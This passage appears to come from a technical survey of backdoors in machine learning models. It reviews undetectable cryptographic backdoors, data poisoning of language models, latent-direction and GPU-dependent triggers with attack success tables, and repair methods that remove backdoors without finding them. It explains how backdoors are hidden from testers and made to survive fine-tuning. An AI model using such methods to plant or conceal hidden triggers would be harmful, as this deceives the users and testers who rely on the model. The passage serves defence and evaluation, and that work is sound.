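A tester who can read the weights has a better chance of noticing the signature check, because Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide it inside the network. The tester still couldn't produce a trigger. In the white-box case, the tester can't detect the backdoor even from the weights, but the same fixed change activates it on every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can copy it. The guarantee is also weaker for the second kind of network. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, the tester's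 advantage there shrinks towards zero, but not fast enough to count as negligible in cryptography.

These theorems are about what a user without the key can find out. Researchers who plant such a backdoor have the key and can measure its ASR before and after a repair in the usual way. The theorems don't imply that ordinary backdoors are undetectable, and many of the tests described earlier detect them.

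Fine-tuning may not remove such a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be rewritten as one about three times as large that gives the same outputs and doesn't change under gradient descent, the usual method of training. Someone who tried to fine-tune it would probably notice that it wasn't changing, which would be suspicious.

### Why poisoned data can't give the same protection

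Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison the training data can't hide the trigger rule this well. Suppose the attacker uses a secret rule to label 1,000 inputs as triggered or not, and ordinary training on these examples installs the rule in a model. A defender with 1,000 labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a model that recognizes triggers about as reliably as the backdoored one. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training will fail as well.

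Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules of the same form that both depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the rule was learnable, but both stayed at chance with the other rule.

The defender in this argument has many labelled triggers, which real defenders rarely have, and Kaneko leaves open how to get them. The proof also covers only reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor. It is most useful to someone who trains a model on other people's data. A user who downloads a finished model can't know whether its maker poisoned the data or changed the weights directly, and the proof doesn't cover direct changes.

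### Backdoors along directions that a network already uses

The white-box theorem covers simple networks that are rarely used for image classification today. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, from May 2026, tries to extend the idea to ResNet18 and a vision transformer, two common designs. Any network that distinguishes deer from horses has some direction in its internal activations that separates them. The attack strengthens such a direction in a trained model, then adds a faint pattern to pictures of deer that shifts their activations along it until the model labels them as horses.

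The proof of undetectability doesn't apply to these networks. It assumes that the weights are drawn from a known distribution and that the secret direction is random. Trained weights follow no known distribution, and the direction in the new attack comes from the boundary between two classes, which a tester can estimate. The paper shows that its change to the weights would match the one in the theorem if the weights were independent and normally distributed, which they aren't. For real networks, the paper conjectures that no practical test can detect the change, and it assumes that the tester has no clean model and can't train one.

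The rest of the evidence comes from experiments on 16 combinations of network, dataset and class pair, using CIFAR-10 and three collections of medical images. The researchers tried three defences that change the weights without retraining: pruning, clipping (which limits how large a weight can be) and adding random noise. They stopped each defence once clean accuracy had fallen by about five percentage points. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for six combinations and the average over all 16.

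| Network and change of class | Clean model | Backdoored | After pruning | After clipping | After noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, basophil to eosinophil (blood cells) | 19% | 96% | 100% | 73% | 89% |
| ResNet18, erythroblast to basophil (blood cells) | 49% | 90% | 66% | 54% | 55% |
| ResNet18, lymphocytes to debris (tissue) | 27% | 88% | 99% | 35% | 68% |
| Transformer, lymphocyte to monocyte (blood cells) | 25% | 98% | 44% | 78% | 71% |
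| Transformer, car to truck (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| Transformer, basal cell carcinoma to melanoma (skin) | 88% | 99% | 99% | 81% | 74% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% | 93% | 88% | 82% | 83% |

The paper concludes that no defence neutralized the backdoor without making the model unusable. This conclusion is convincing for the first row of the table, where the ASR stayed far above the clean model's 19%. But the same triggers worked on clean models 53% of the time on average, so much of the ASR after a defence may come from ordinary adversarial vulnerability. After clipping, the tissue backdoor succeeded on 35% of pictures, only 8 points more than on a clean model. In the skin example, clipping and noise brought the ASR below the clean model's. These comparisons are rough because the clean models in the table had not been through the same defences.

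The paper reports that the ASR remained high over five epochs of fine-tuning, whether or not the researchers had pruned the model first, and graphs this for the first row of the table. The researchers stopped there because long enough fine-tuning amounts to retraining and removes the backdoor. Neural Cleanse did not detect the backdoor in any of the 16 combinations.

The attack also lowered ResNet18's clean accuracy, by five points or more in four of the eight combinations and by nine points in the worst one. The transformer lost at most three points. A user who knew how accurate a ResNet18 without a backdoor should be might become suspicious, whereas the black-box backdoor from 2022 leaves accuracy essentially unchanged.

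### When the answer depends on the computer

A test result may not hold on another computer, even for the same input. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) created models that give a chosen picture one label on one graphics processor (GPU) and a different label on another. The trigger is the hardware rather than anything in the picture.

Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. Different GPUs add in different orders. In one demonstration, a calculation whose exact result is 1 gave 0.99999994 on an Nvidia A100 and 0.99999905 on an Nvidia H100. Differences this small rarely affect a label, but they can when the two highest class scores are almost equal. The attack changes the model so that the chosen picture's top two scores are almost equal and its label differs between GPUs.

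Möller and colleagues tested three network designs on five GPU set-ups, with 100 randomly chosen pictures for each pair of set-ups. At standard 32-bit precision, the attack's average success rate for each GPU was between 94% and 100%, except for an A100 and a virtual version of the same chip. These two gave identical results on ResNet-18, so the attack could not work on that pair, and their averages fell to 75%. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

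Suppose a company tests such a model on an A100 and then runs it on an H100. The chosen picture gets the correct label every time on the A100. Testing the model on both GPUs would reveal the difference only if the test included that picture. The attack works on only a few pictures per model (its success rate was above 50% for up to four at once), so a random sample would almost certainly miss them.

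Möller and colleagues also changed the batch size, the number of pictures the model processes together. In some cases the attack still worked almost every time, and in others its success rate fell to about 50%, 20% or almost zero. When they used lower-precision numbers for part of the calculation, 10% to 25% of the backdoors still worked. A tester should therefore use the same hardware, batch size and number format as the finished service, report them with the results, and repeat the tests if any of them changes.

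Hardware can also affect a comparison when no one is attacking the model. In one version of the attack, the researchers moved the chosen picture close to a tie without adjusting the rounding differences, and the two GPUs still disagreed 56% of the time. An ordinary repair could move some pictures close to a tie by accident. A tester measuring churn should therefore run both models on the same machine, because otherwise some of the disagreement may come from the hardware.

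These backdoors are easy to remove. After one step of fine-tuning on clean data, 6.0% of them still worked in the vision transformer, 0.3% in ResNet-18 and none in EfficientNet. Retraining the model to repair it would probably destroy them even if nobody knew they were there.

### Guarantees that come from the repair

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without first finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. The repairs they designed produce practically the same result from any accurate starting model. If the result doesn't depend on whether the original model had a backdoor, the attacker can't influence it.

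The guarantee holds only if the original model is accurate on average and the correct answers follow a certain kind of pattern. The defender can check the first condition with a random sample of labelled inputs. The second is an assumption about the task, which the attacker doesn't control.

The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers in a fixed range, starting again from zero when it passes the end, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y* reliably, the user picks a random number *u*, uses the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then uses it to add the two results, so that *u* cancels out. The three calls give a wrong answer at most 45% of the time, so the user can repeat this with new values of *u* and take the most common answer, without finding out which inputs the program gets wrong.

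The simplest repair for a machine learning model works in a similar way. Suppose the model predicts a number from *n* measurements, and the correct answer is close to a linear function of them. To get a safe answer for one input, the defender:

1. picks two random points that lie on a straight line with the input;
2. asks the model for its predictions at both points;
3. extends the line through these predictions to the input;
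4. repeats this with new points and takes the median.

The method chooses the points so that each one, taken alone, is equally likely to be any possible input. An attacker who corrupted the answers at many of these points would make the model inaccurate, and the first check would reveal it. The guarantee therefore covers every input, including one the attacker chose, except for a negligible chance of failure, whereas the 3/*n* bound covers only random inputs.

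This method differs from averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of the suspicious input, which Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analysed in 2022. Averaging protects only against triggers that change the input by less than the added noise. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can use a larger trigger or corrupt the model's answers to all inputs near a given one.

The second type of repair produces a complete new model. It applies when each input is a list of *n* values, each either +1 or −1, and all such lists are equally likely. Any function of such a list is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some of the values. The function is Fourier-heavy if every parity it uses has an absolute weight of at least some threshold τ. To hide one of these parities, an attacker would have to change its weight by at least τ/2, which would add at least τ<sup>2</sup>/4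 to the model's mean squared error. All of these parities are therefore still visible in a sufficiently accurate model. The repair finds them in the suspicious model, re-estimates their weights from new labelled data and builds a new model from them.

| Correct answers are close to | Distribution of inputs | What the repair returns | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| a Fourier-heavy function | uniform over all lists of *n* values of +1 or −1 | a new model | the original's squared error can be at most on the order of τ<sup>2</sup> |
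| a linear function | uniform on a bounded convex set | an answer for one input | the permitted error grows by a factor of 20*n* |
| a polynomial of degree *d* | uniform on a bounded convex set | an answer for one input | the permitted error grows by a factor on the order of (*nd*<sup>2</sup>)<sup>d</sup> |

A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points. The linear repair works better if the only noise in the correct answers is random and well behaved. The attacker then can't shift the average prediction for an input, and the error grows more slowly with *n*.

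The repairs require a very accurate original model. With 100 measurements, a linear repair whose answer is guaranteed to be within 1 unit needs a model that is within 0.0005 units on nearly all inputs. For decision trees whose depth is at most the base-2 logarithm of *n*, which are Fourier-heavy functions, the original model's error rate has to be on the order of 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>, or about one in a million when *n* is 1,000. If the model is that accurate, the repair takes far less computation than the known methods for learning such a function from random examples.

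None of these guarantees covers an ordinary image classifier. Photographs are not spread evenly over all possible combinations of pixel values, and nobody has proved that their labels follow any of these patterns. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar repairs could work on real models. They also show that no secure repair can work for every possible distribution of data, so a defender must always assume something about the task. For some tasks, including certain nearly linear ones, the defender can test that assumption on a small labelled sample.
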